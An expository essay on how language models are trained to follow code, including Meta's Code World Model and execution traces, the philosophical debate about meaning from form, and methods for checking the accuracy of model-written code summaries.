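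Many developers then train a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use its scores as rewards. A rater who hasn't read 3,000 lines of code can judge whether a summary is clear far more easily than whether it is correct, so this kind of training may improve the impression a summary makes more than its accuracy. Meta left this step out of Code World Model because it wasn't trying to build a general chatbot.

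Rewards based on running tests are harder to earn by sounding right. For coding contests, the model wrote a program and a separate service ran it. The reward was 1 if the program passed every test within the time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise. For repairs to real software, the reward was 1 if the model's change passed all of a set of hidden tests. If the change failed any of them, the reward was 0 if it looked enough like the human programmer's change and −1 if it didn't, so resemblance could still raise the reward.

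Meta's training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that two of eight equally long attempts at a contest problem pass, and that a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1. The average reward is then −0.5, so each passing attempt is 1.5 above the average and each failing one is 0.5 below it. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and the tokens in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards don't differ, so the method skips the problem.

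After this stage the model has learned more than text prediction, since its rewards depended on what its programs did when run. But each attempt gets a single reward, which doesn't identify the line that went wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so a memorised solution gets the same reward as one the model worked out. *CWM* acknowledges this risk in mathematics, where the team removed problems the model already solved every time, partly to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that ended in a remembered answer. The rewards are also for writing code, and a model could improve much more at that than at describing code written by others.

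### Training on records of execution

Meta's team thinks that a model needs to learn what code does as well as what it looks like, and that ordinary pretraining is not enough. It therefore collected execution traces, which record each line a program runs and the values of its variables at that moment. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs generated partly at random and partly by another language model. It also traced the tests of more than 21,000 software repositories.

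Each trace alternates between the program's current values and the line about to run. The table shows the start of the trace of `apply_discount` for the prices 50, 120 and 80 and a limit of 100. Meta's format uses an ellipsis for unchanged values, but the table leaves those values out.

| Values that have just changed | Line about to run |
|---|---|
| `prices` = [50, 120, 80], `limit` = 100 | `total = 0` |
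| `total` = 0 | `for price in prices:` |
| `price` = 50 | `if price > limit:` |
| None | `total = total + price` |
| `total` = 50 | `for price in prices:` |
| `price` = 120 | `if price > limit:` |
| None | `price = price * 0.9` |
| `price` = 108 | `total = total + price` |
| `total` = 158 | `for price in prices:` |

Four more lines run before the function returns 238. The model trains on traces like this with the ordinary next-token loss, but the text contains values, such as 108 and 158, that don't appear in the source code. The line that follows `if price > limit:` also differs between the first price and the second, so a model has to use the comparison to predict that line reliably.

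Meta added two further kinds of record. The first was 75 million traces that another model had rewritten as explanations in ordinary language. The team dropped those that ended in the wrong result. The second was three million sessions in which a coding system tried to fix faults in real software. In 45% of these sessions, the team had created the fault itself, for example by swapping two variables or replacing an operator. A model with this training has practised on edits much like changing `>` to `<` in `apply_discount`, which matters when interpreting its ability to notice such an edit.

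To measure what each kind of data contributed, the team trained several smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures. In one test, CruxEval, a model must predict what a short Python function returns for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. Adding traces raised the score for predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9% and the score for finding inputs from 45.8% to 51.5%. Traces did not help the models repair real software. They succeeded 18.6% of the time without traces and 18.4% with them. That rate rose to 22.1% only when the team added the recorded repair sessions.

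The large gain in predicting outputs shows that ordinary training had left out something that text can supply. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since CruxEval's short functions resemble those in the traces. The flat result on repairs is a reason not to treat comprehension as one quantity. In terms of the Block Model, the traces improved what the models could say about a function as it runs, but did not measurably help them find and fix a fault in a larger program.

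The full-sized model was much more accurate when it wrote out its steps. It got 66.6% of CruxEval outputs right when asked for them straight away, or 58.1% in the trace format. It got 87.7% right when it wrote the whole trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language first.

### Jumping ahead and losing the place

Programmers looking for a fault rarely read a whole trace. They use a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and displays its variables. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) rearranged Meta's traces to include debugger commands, such as stepping over a function call or running on to a given line. The model has to predict the variables' values where the program would pause. For `apply_discount`, it might have to go directly from the first line to `return total` and give `total` as 238.

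With this further training, Code World Model got 83.2% of CruxEval outputs right in a single jump when the prompt included the line to jump to, and 77.9% when it did not. The 77.9% is the fairer figure to compare with the original model's 58.1%. A model with only 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on these sequences alone, reached 57.7% with the line given. Both models became less accurate as the jump skipped more of the program's run. Most errors on individual jumps were in the values of variables, and the models were much better at predicting which line would come next.

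These jumps bear on the internal-model standard because the model outputs no intermediate values, so any computation between the two points must happen in its activations. The decline over longer jumps is consistent with the model computing more steps, but also with guessing, since more distant values are harder to guess.

Beck and colleagues also trained the models to predict an input that could have produced a given output. Different inputs can give the same output, as when `apply_discount`, with a limit of 100, returns 238 for 50, 120 and 80, and also for 100, 100 and 38. On CruxEval the researchers therefore accepted any input that gave the right output, and the larger model found one 66.5% of the time.

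Even a model with all this practice is an unreliable interpreter. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where Code World Model goes wrong when it writes full traces. One problem is that traces can get too long. With 1,000 prices, `apply_discount` would execute more than 3,000 lines, each of which adds text to the trace. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, nearly half of the failures were traces that reached the length limit before finishing.

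Text values cause a different problem. They account for 46% of CruxEval's outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Rahmani built small programs that nest five functions. The model got all 70 right when they worked on numbers, lists and other data that wasn't text. With text, it got 75% right for two nested functions and 25% for five, although it averaged 95.3% on the same functions applied singly. If the errors were independent, that average would predict about 79% for five nested functions.

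This failure probably comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The separator `-.` is one token on its own, but the tokenizer cuts `a-.-.b` at different points, so that token never appears in it. A model asked to split the text at the separator has no matching token to find. Anyone reading the characters would see the separator at once, and the failure has little to do with whether the model follows the program's structure.

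The last experiment used programs that reshuffle the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times. Code World Model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually failed by writing the wrong next line, which made every later value wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases. So it could carry out the steps but lost track of which came next. The neural debuggers had more success with lines than with values, but they were working on ordinary functions. A shuffling program consists of dozens of nearly identical lines, and it is easy to see how a model could copy the wrong one.

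### What remains missing

A model without tools summarises a program without running it. It computes each token using a fixed number of layers, 64 in Code World Model, so it can't work through 1,000 iterations of a loop before writing the first word. It can write out intermediate steps and build on them, which explains much of the difference between 66.6% and 94.3%. A full trace of a 3,000-line program would usually be far too long, so the model has to select which steps to write out.

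Execution traces are also incomplete. Meta's recorder did not capture global variables or any effects outside the program, such as a deleted record or a sent email. *CodeAlchemy* ran each file three times and discarded the roughly 75% whose traces were empty or inconsistent. This makes sense, because a model can't learn to predict what varies at random. But it also excludes many programs that depend on a network, a clock or what other users are doing, and maintainers often worry most about how those programs behave.

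Training also doesn't supply the reasons behind code if nobody wrote them down, such as a shop's promise to one customer. Tests reflect what a programmer thinks users need, so rewarding a model for passing them doesn't expose it to the users themselves.

### Whether text alone can convey meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on form, the marks themselves, cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language. In conversation, that something is what the speaker intends to convey, and to understand an expression is to recover that intention. Training on form alone supplies only the expressions, so the system never encounters the other side of the relation.

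Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can only repeat praise that worked before, because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice.

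In a second thought experiment, a developer trains a language model on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of inputs and outputs, and then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They call the test "ridiculous" and unfair, and use it to show that the training never included what the model would need.

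Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends having students engage with the counter-arguments, and the Java example is a good place to begin. Before publication, people pointed out to Bender and Koller that real collections of Java include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. This condition seems too strong, because the loss falls when a model gives `238` a high probability in the right place, even if nobody has explained `assert` to it. A more serious difficulty is that such tokens are scarce.

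The argument also suits code badly because a program's inputs and outputs can appear in the training data. In conversation, the word "coconut" refers to something the octopus has never come across, whereas the inputs and output of `apply_discount` are numbers that can appear in the same text as the program. Bender and Koller say that a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it, and models trained on traces can do this for many short functions. Their argument covers only systems that learn from form, and they allow that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. These models therefore don't refute the argument, but even if it is sound, it doesn't apply to a model that has trained on traces or executed tests.

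"Climbing towards NLU" also replies to the view that enough text would be sufficient. It argues that, because people keep having new things to say, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner without contact with the world might find a general rule instead of memorising, just as seven lines of Python replace a table of a trillion discounts. The argument remains stronger for the situation model, the part of a summary that concerns stock, customers and money.

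*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, extends this criticism. Much of the paper concerns other risks of large models, including biased training data and environmental costs. It describes a language model as joining forms of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and warns that people tend to read meaning into the result. The warning applies well to code summaries. "Applies a discount to a list of prices, subject to a limit" can seem precise to a reader who already has one of the four discount functions in mind. But as an account of how the model works, the description depends on the earlier argument about form, and so faces the same difficulty when code appears alongside its results.

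In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith consider a learner that can find out whether two expressions are equal in a given context, which is roughly the information an assertion in code provides. The learner has to produce representations that match if and only if the expressions have the same meaning. Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In such a language, `2 + 3` equals `5` everywhere, so one comparison is enough to show that they have the same meaning.

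Programs with variables are harder because two expressions can agree in some contexts and differ in others. `total + price` equals `total` only when the price is 0, so a learner that has compared two expressions in many contexts may still not know whether they agree in the rest. Merrill and colleagues show that for some classes of language with variables, no procedure can recover the full set of equivalences from assertions. They conclude that assertions don't provide enough information to reproduce meaning completely.

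The proof concerns perfect success over whole classes of languages. A model could fall well short of that and still answer nearly every question a maintainer would ask, as human programmers do. Traces also provide more information than the learner in the proof receives, because they include the values at each step as well as whether two expressions came out equal. The result undermines the hope that a model must eventually learn everything about what programs mean from tests in public code, but a model could still learn some of it that way.

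### From the objective to the mechanism

The loss formula doesn't support the stronger sceptical claim that a model trained to predict text can only complete patterns. A model could give `238` a probability of 0.8 by memorising the test, guessing well or carrying out the additions, and the loss would be 0.22 nats in each case. The three methods would perform very differently on a new function. Training on many varied functions therefore favours a general method, provided the network can carry one out and the adjustments made in training happen to find it. Whether they do is an empirical question, which Jin and Rinard, for example, investigated by looking inside a small model trained on programs.

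Sceptics have a better argument in the repetitiveness of code. Recognising familiar patterns lowers the loss on nearly every line, while working through the program lowers it on only a few tokens. A model with limited capacity and 64 layers may well use most of that capacity for patterns and not learn to work through programs. Results from Meta's smaller models are consistent with this. After training on seven trillion tokens, those trained without execution traces gave the right output for fewer than half of CruxEval's short functions.

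The same experiment is evidence against blaming the training objective. Meta kept next-token prediction and changed the training text, and the score rose by almost 30 percentage points. The 1.8-billion-parameter debugger model also learned only by predicting tokens. Predicting text can evidently produce a model that gives the results of unfamiliar code, if enough of the text depends on those results. Such a model may still use a collection of shortcuts, but showing this requires evidence from its behaviour or internal workings.

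Asperti and colleagues defend the sceptical view in a review that first appeared in 2025. They grant that language models have a "surprisingly robust" ability to keep track of a program's state (its variables and its position in the code), but say this ability is not grounded in "a genuine internal simulation of execution". They argue that models exploit regularities in how programmers declare, update and use variables, and so produce text that reads as if they were following the program. They expect the appearance of tracking to break down when the code departs from familiar templates.

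That expectation can be tested. The claim about simulation has less support. Asperti and colleagues argue for it mainly by describing where the ability came from, but a model could in principle learn a real procedure from regularities in text. They also qualify the claim later in the review, where they write that models do maintain an internal state that is "distributed, soft, and probabilistic". So they deny only that this state is an exact, symbolic record like the one Python keeps. The internal-model standard doesn't require such a record, so a distributed state could meet it.

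Code World Model followed the shuffled variables successfully once it had the right lines. This is some evidence that it doesn't rely on templates, because no common phrase predicts which value a variable will hold after 128 shuffles. But the model wrote down all five values after every step, so it only had to make one update at a time. Most of the state it was tracking was in its own written output, and Asperti and colleagues would readily accept that a model can keep state there.

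## Checking a long summary against the code

Training can give a model some ability to follow code, but the model may not have used it on a given program. A natural first step is to check whether the summary is true of the code. A reader can do this for `apply_discount` in a minute. Researchers who compare models on thousands of functions need an automatic score, and the scores they have most often used measure how closely a summary resembles another description.

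### Counting shared words

These scores compare the model's summary with a reference, usually the comment a programmer wrote for the same function. *Improved Code Summarization via a Graph Neural Network* (2020) explains the two most common scores, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU is roughly the proportion of the model's summary that also appears in the reference, and ROUGE is the proportion of the reference that appears in the model's summary. Both can count single words or longer runs of words.

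Suppose the reference for `apply_discount` is "apply a discount to prices above the limit". Here is how two summaries would score:

| Summary | True? | Reference words it shares | ROUGE (single words) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apply a discount to prices below the limit" | No | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| "sum a list, taking 10% off each item dearer than a threshold" | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 |

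The usual form of BLEU combines the shares of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that occur in the reference. For the false summary these are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and the fourth root of their product, 0.125, gives a score of 0.59. The true summary shares only the word "a" with the reference, so it has no matching pairs and scores zero. Replacing "above" with "below" reverses the meaning but removes no more single-word matches than replacing "the" would.

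Scores like these agree only loosely with human judgement. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), BLEU had a correlation of about 0.45 with people's ratings of accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports an earlier finding that a difference of less than two points between models does not reliably predict which one people would rate higher. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) describes an experiment in which BLEU and ROUGE had no correlation with how well participants understood the code. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, does include a study in which higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings, but the review also found that weak agreement was a recurring problem.

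Scoring a summary by its resemblance to the developers' own description is unreliable, partly because it would penalise a model for writing something better. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), nine people rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three people rating each one. For the Java functions, the developers' descriptions averaged 2.97 out of 5 for content, while those by OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo averaged 4.68.

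### Asking another model to judge

Many researchers now ask a second language model to rate a summary against the code. Crupi and colleagues compared five such judges with their human raters, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human raters was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. The human raters agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.69, so the model was not far behind them on Python. The smaller judges were not useful, and one of them gave nearly every summary a 4.

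GPT-4-turbo showed no bias towards its own summaries, but it rated summaries from every source somewhat too high, especially the worst ones. It was much worse at judging code than at judging summaries. When Crupi and colleagues had it decide whether Java functions met their written requirements, it accepted about half of the faulty ones. A model that misses faults in code will probably also miss some false statements about code, even if its ratings of summaries look sensible.

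Other biases of model judges make this worse. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists sensitivity to length, the order of the candidates and expressions of uncertainty. A long, confident summary could therefore score higher whether or not it is true. The judge may also share the summariser's biases. If both models tend to associate discounts with expensive items, neither is likely to detect that this program discounts cheap ones.

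### Checking each sentence

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, replaced the single rating with many small checks. To find out how models go wrong, three annotators first read 300 summaries, which three models had written for 100 functions from popular projects, and found 384 faults. About 35% misdescribed what the code does, and 33% were additions that nothing in the code supported. Wrong types, such as calling a list a string, made up 15%, and wrong names 14%. Even the best model, GPT-4o-mini, had 93 faults in its 100 summaries. The models were small or old, so the mix of faults is probably a better guide to current models than the rate.

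ReFEree turns those four kinds of fault into yes-or-no questions and works like this:

1. A parser finds the definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the code uses directly, including those in other files.
2. The method splits the summary into sentences.
3. A language model checks each sentence for each kind of fault, with the code and those definitions in front of it.
4. The score is the proportion of checks that find no fault.

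If a five-sentence summary of `apply_discount` made only one error, saying that the discount goes to cheap items, it would pass 19 of 20 checks and score 0.95. Averaging can therefore hide a fatal error, so the list of failed checks is more useful to a reader than the score.

To test the method, Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT write summaries of 2,055 functions from 125 projects, telling it to include at least one false sentence in each summary. Language models proposed a rating for each summary, and three people confirmed or corrected it. The table shows how well several methods agreed with the final ratings, as an average of three correlation measures.

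| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE (longest shared sequence) | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| One overall rating from a model (G-Eval) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Many small claims, one test for each (FActScore) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ReFEree without the related definitions | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ReFEree | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BLEU does far worse here than in the 2022 study, probably because all the summaries were long, fluent and about the right function, and differed in a few false details. Current models also write summaries like this, so word overlap is least useful for the summaries that readers most need help checking. Definitions from elsewhere in the project account for most of ReFEree's improvement over a single rating for Python code, and about half of it for Java.

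On individual checks, ReFEree was right about 93% of the time in both languages. That is a clear improvement on always giving the more common answer, which would have been right in about 63% of the Python checks. The test favoured ReFEree, though, because the false sentences followed the same four patterns that the method looks for. ReFEree also doesn't test for omissions, so a summary as vague as "Works with prices" would get full marks. Its parser follows only direct dependencies, so it mostly can't check a fact that depends on a chain of five functions.

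### Rebuilding the code from the summary

A different approach is to see whether someone could write the program from its summary. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), one model describes a piece of code. The researchers replace the code with this description, have a model write the code again, and run the project's own tests. If the new code passes, the description probably contained what mattered. Because a model can sometimes guess missing code from its surroundings, the researchers also try an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", and measure how much the real description improves on it.

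Most functions with published summaries have no tests. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, therefore run the original function and the one rebuilt from the summary on automatically generated inputs, and score the summary by the proportion of inputs on which the outputs match. A function rebuilt from the false summary with "below" would return 237 for the prices 50, 120 and 80, where the original returns 238, so the error can be seen without interpreting the summary's wording.

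Dristi and Dwyer compared this score with their own judgement on 100 pairs of summaries, each pair describing the same function. They kept the 84 pairs in which they independently picked the same summary as more correct, and the rebuilding score was higher for that summary in 96% of them. Two much stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, rated the same summaries directly and put the more correct one ahead in only 51% and 60% of pairs, respectively. Ties counted as misses, so 51% doesn't mean that Gemini was guessing. But both models were given the code and still often missed a difference that running it revealed.

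The method can give a high score to a flawed summary. If a summary of `apply_discount` wrongly included prices exactly at the limit, the rebuilt function would differ from the original only when a price equalled the limit. With three prices and a limit drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, that happens about 0.3% of the time, so the summary would score 0.997. The second model also sees the function's first line, which contains its name and inputs, so it may guess the rest correctly even from a poor summary.

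A more serious problem for judging understanding is that the easiest summary to rebuild code from is a line-by-line translation. Dristi and Dwyer found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote summaries that listed the steps and reused words from the code. Gemini averaged 0.88 for correctness over a pool of 500 Python functions, while Phi-3.5 Mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 0.82. Someone could translate all seven lines of `apply_discount` into English without noticing that an item marked 105 ends up cheaper than one marked 100.

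### How a model reads a long program

These methods all work on one function at a time. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) observes that most sets of questions about code have also been limited to single functions. Much of what a summary of a 3,000-line program has to get right is how the functions interact.

If the program fits in the context window, the model can read it in one pass, though most of the lines are irrelevant to any one sentence of the summary. The model can also work as an agent, using tools to search the files and deciding what to open next. An agent can handle programs far larger than its context window, but it may never open a file that changes the meaning of everything else.

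Some systems use a search engine to give the model passages that resemble the question. In *SWE-QA*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) found that for questions that depended on two or three passages from a project, the top ten search results contained on average 45% of the relevant passages. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed relevant passages, in which case the error isn't evidence about what the model can follow.

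### Questions that span functions and files

Elkoussy and Perez also tested models by giving them the relevant passages, so they didn't have to search for them. They generated 9,072 multiple-choice questions from 12 Python projects. Half of the questions use two passages and link the definition of something to its use elsewhere. The rest involve two parts that interact across three passages. Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25%. The best of 15 models, Llama-3.3-70B, got 74.4%, with 78.8% on two passages and 70.0% on three. Almost every other model also did worse on three. Adding irrelevant passages from the same project lowered Llama's score by only 0.1 points, but each passage was at most 1,000 characters, so this was far less irrelevant text than 3,000 lines.

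These figures may be unreliable. A model with just 3 billion parameters wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. Elkoussy and Perez corrected 66 answers where nearly all the better models agreed on a different one, but this could not catch errors where the models disagreed. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 61%, while a Gemma model with 4 billion scored 72%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that DeepSeek-R1's architecture may explain its low score. A faulty answer key seems at least as likely, because a model that interpreted the code correctly would be marked wrong wherever the model that wrote the questions had misinterpreted it. Most of the models tested were also small or already old.

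Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, tested four leading models of early 2026 to find out how much of each score came from reading the code. They prepared 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects, which ranged in size from 151 to 2,894 Python files. A typical question might be where a web framework decides which code handles a request. The models worked as agents that could list folders, search the code and open files for up to 60 turns. They could hold 200,000 characters at once, roughly the length of a 3,000-line program.

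Each model answered every question three times: without the code, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with everything. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity.

| Model | Without the code | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
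| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

These are average marks, so 0.857 doesn't mean that 86% of the answers were right. The gain from 0.500 to 0.857 is good evidence that the models found and used information in the code. But a model that had seen none of the code could still get half the marks. Some of this must be memory, since these projects and their documentation are widely available online, and some comes from the marking. On a separate set of 100 questions that Zhang and colleagues drew from the documentation, the models without code averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for specificity (naming particular files and functions), but only between 2.4 and 3.3 for accuracy. A model can evidently be specific about code it hasn't read, so exact names in a summary prove little until someone checks them.

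This problem may have been worse in older tests. According to *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), models on existing benchmarks often did only marginally better with full access to a project than with no code. Its own 260 questions went through a filter meant to keep only those that require exploring the code. Any score on a famous project is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the model's score without the code.

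Documentation added almost nothing in Zhang and colleagues' main test, largely because they had removed claims that depended on it from the reference answers. On the 100 questions drawn from the documentation, it raised the mean score from 0.860 to 0.931. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers and was also one of the models tested, although DeepSeek matched it when given only the code. No person validated the questions or the marks. *SWE-QA* (2025), a different benchmark from Elkoussy and Perez's of the same title, offers some reassurance. It has 720 questions on 15 Python projects and reports that human ratings agreed closely with a model judge's, but its judge and questions were not the ones Zhang and colleagues used.

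Models look less capable when tested on questions from working developers. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew and Vaishampayan (2026) collected 1,318 such questions, with accepted answers, about 134 open-source Java projects. Accuracy remained limited even when they supplied relevant files or a dependency graph. Their set-up differs in too many ways for a direct comparison, but developers tend to ask about what they couldn't work out themselves, and those questions are probably harder than the ones a model generates.

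### Checking a sample of claims

Question sets also leave out part of what a summary requires. With a question, the model knows roughly what to look for, whereas a model that summarises a program has to decide what matters. Someone who wants to judge a particular summary of a 3,000-line program can do so by hand, without reading every line:

1. Split the summary into claims that could each be false on their own. "Discounts expensive items and emails the invoices" contains two.
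2. Sort the claims by level, much as in the Block Model: a single line, a function, a relation between parts, or the whole program.
3. Draw a random sample, with each level represented in proportion to its size.
4. Check every claim in the sample against the code, by running it where possible.

The table shows one claim at each level for an imaginary billing program that contains `apply_discount`.

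| Level | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Line | The discount is 10% | Read the line |
| Function | `apply_discount` discounts each item above the limit and returns the total | Run it on 50, 120 and 80 with a limit of 100, and expect 238 |
| Relation | The limit for discounts also decides which orders wait for a manager's approval | Change the limit and see whether both change |
| Whole | The program turns a day's orders into invoices | Run it on a few invented orders |

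Inputs for these checks should reveal likely mistakes. Prices of 50 and 80 alone would give a total of 130 whether the function discounted the full price of each item above 100 or only the part of the price above 100.

Suppose that a detailed summary makes several hundred claims, and that 3 of the 60 in the sample are false. The error rate in the sample is 5%, but another sample could easily have contained one false claim or seven. The simplest 95% interval, 5% plus or minus 5.5 points, would extend below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

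(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of claims sampled, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, the interval is about 1.7% to 13.7%, so anywhere from one in sixty to one in seven of the summary's claims might be false. A sample of 300 with 15 false claims would narrow the interval to between 3.1% and 8.1%, but checking it would take five times as much work.

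Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because errors come in groups. A model that has misread what the limit does may make four false claims about it, and the formula treats them as four independent mistakes. The overall error rate can also hide a higher rate among the claims that matter to a maintainer about to change the limit, such as those about relations. If 15 of the 60 claims were about relations and included all three errors, the error rate for relations would be 20%, with an interval of about 7% to 45%, although the summary as a whole was 95% accurate.

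The checker should score claims about purpose separately, such as "The shop uses this discount to clear old stock", because they can't be verified from the code. Vague claims, such as "Applies a discount subject to a limit", should get less credit than specific ones. Checking a sample of the summary's claims can't show what the summary leaves out, so the checker should also list the most important facts about the program before reading the summary, then count how many it includes.

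### Where a true claim could have come from

Claims about how parts of the code relate are the best evidence that a model understands its structure, because a model can more easily produce other kinds of claims by rephrasing a line or relying on names and familiar patterns. The claim that the same limit controls both discounts and approvals is harder to produce in these ways, because it may not appear on any single line and most billing programs don't work that way. But getting a common relation right shows little. For example, nearly every program that loads a database password uses it to connect to a database.

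Even a surprising relation may be stated in a comment, so a model could reach 95% accuracy by any mixture of tracing the code, reading comments, recalling the project and guessing well. This is why Haldar and Hockenmaier altered the names in code before asking models to summarise it.

A reader can take an easy precaution, adapted from the test in which Zhang and colleagues withheld the code. The model is given only the names of the program's files and functions and writes a summary from those. The reader then sets aside every claim in the real summary that also appears in this guess. For the billing program, the guess would probably include invoices, discounts and a limit. If it didn't include the link between the limit and the manager's approval, the model must have got that link from the rest of the text, either the code or a comment.

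## Taking away the names and comments

Researchers test how much a summary depends on names and comments by renaming everything the programmer named, deleting the comments and asking the model to summarise the code again. This is a mild form of obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. Stronger forms also rearrange the code or add lines that do nothing.

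### One function under three sets of names

Here is `apply_discount` with neutral names:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if d > b:
            d = d * 0.9
        c = c + d
    return c
```

And here it is with misleading ones:

```python
def count_late_orders(orders, deadline):
    count = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order > deadline:
            order = order * 0.9
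        count = count + order
    return count
```

Both versions still return 238 for the values 50, 120 and 80 and a limit of 100. A good summary of the neutral version would be "Adds up a list of numbers, reducing each number above a threshold by 10%." This describes the behaviour fully but doesn't mention prices or a discount, which a reader could now only guess at from the 0.9. A model's summary can also become vaguer about purpose, but it should still be as precise about the comparison, the 10% and the total.

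Someone who relied on the names in the misleading version would write "Counts the orders that arrived after the deadline". That would be wrong, because `count` goes from 50 to 158 to 238, and a count of three orders can't exceed three.

To prepare a real program for this test, researchers have to change every use of a name at once and leave alone the names that belong to Python or outside libraries. They can run the program's tests before and after renaming to confirm that its behaviour hasn't changed. Text inside quotation marks can still reveal the program's purpose, since renaming doesn't change an error message such as "Invoice already paid".

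### How early models used the function's name

In *Code Summarization*, Sontakke, Patwardhan and colleagues (2022) found that the specialised summarising models of the time relied heavily on comments and names, and wrote worse summaries without them. The summaries were poor even with them, so the result is weak evidence about later systems.

Two years later, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, compared the effect of removing a function's name with the effect of removing its code. They removed the comments from nearly 15,000 Python functions, then altered each function in four separate ways. To hide the name, they shifted each letter one place along the alphabet, which would turn `apply_discount` into `bqqmz_ejtdpvou`. In the other three versions, they replaced the name with another function's, deleted all the keywords,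 operators and punctuation, or deleted everything after the first line. The scores here measure word overlap (BLEU) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | CodeT5 (0.2 billion parameters) | PaLM 2 (340 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.41 |
| Function's name hidden | 11.59 | 18.72 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 11.34 | 15.69 | 21.23 |
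| Words without keywords, operators or punctuation | 13.96 | 11.92 | 18.42 |
| First line only | 13.94 | 11.90 | 18.16 |

CodeT5 scored higher when given only the function's first line than when given the entire function with its name hidden. The two larger models show the opposite pattern. Hiding the name lowered Llama 2's score by about one point, while removing the structure lowered it by four, so the model was using information from the code that the name didn't supply.

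The last row casts doubt on the test, because Llama 2 kept four fifths of its score when given only a function's first line. Many programmers' descriptions restate the function's name, and a model can match such a description without reading further. Hiding the name also left other clues in place. In one of Haldar and Hockenmaier's examples, a function extracts a video's identifier from a web address, and its body lists several YouTube addresses. The variables also kept their names. The experiment therefore measures how much these models used the function's name, with a score that rewards using it.

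### Wrong comments

A comment can also be false, often because somebody changed the code and forgot to update the comment. In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, Macke and Doyle (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for 164 short Python functions. Each test passes only if the model has predicted the function's result correctly.

Without comments, 78.5% of GPT-4's tests passed. Neither adding the correct description nor replacing the names with random strings made a significant difference. Inserting a comment from a different function lowered GPT-4's pass rate to 68.1%, and GPT-3.5's from 44.7% to 22.1%.

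The drop shows that the models gave weight to comments, but it doesn't show that they couldn't follow the code. Macke and Doyle did not tell the models which of the two to trust. If a comment above `apply_discount` claimed that it counts late orders, a human tester might well write a test that expects a count, and when it failed, the programmer would learn that the comment and the code disagree. The weight the models gave to comments is still a good reason to be careful with summaries of old and badly maintained programs.

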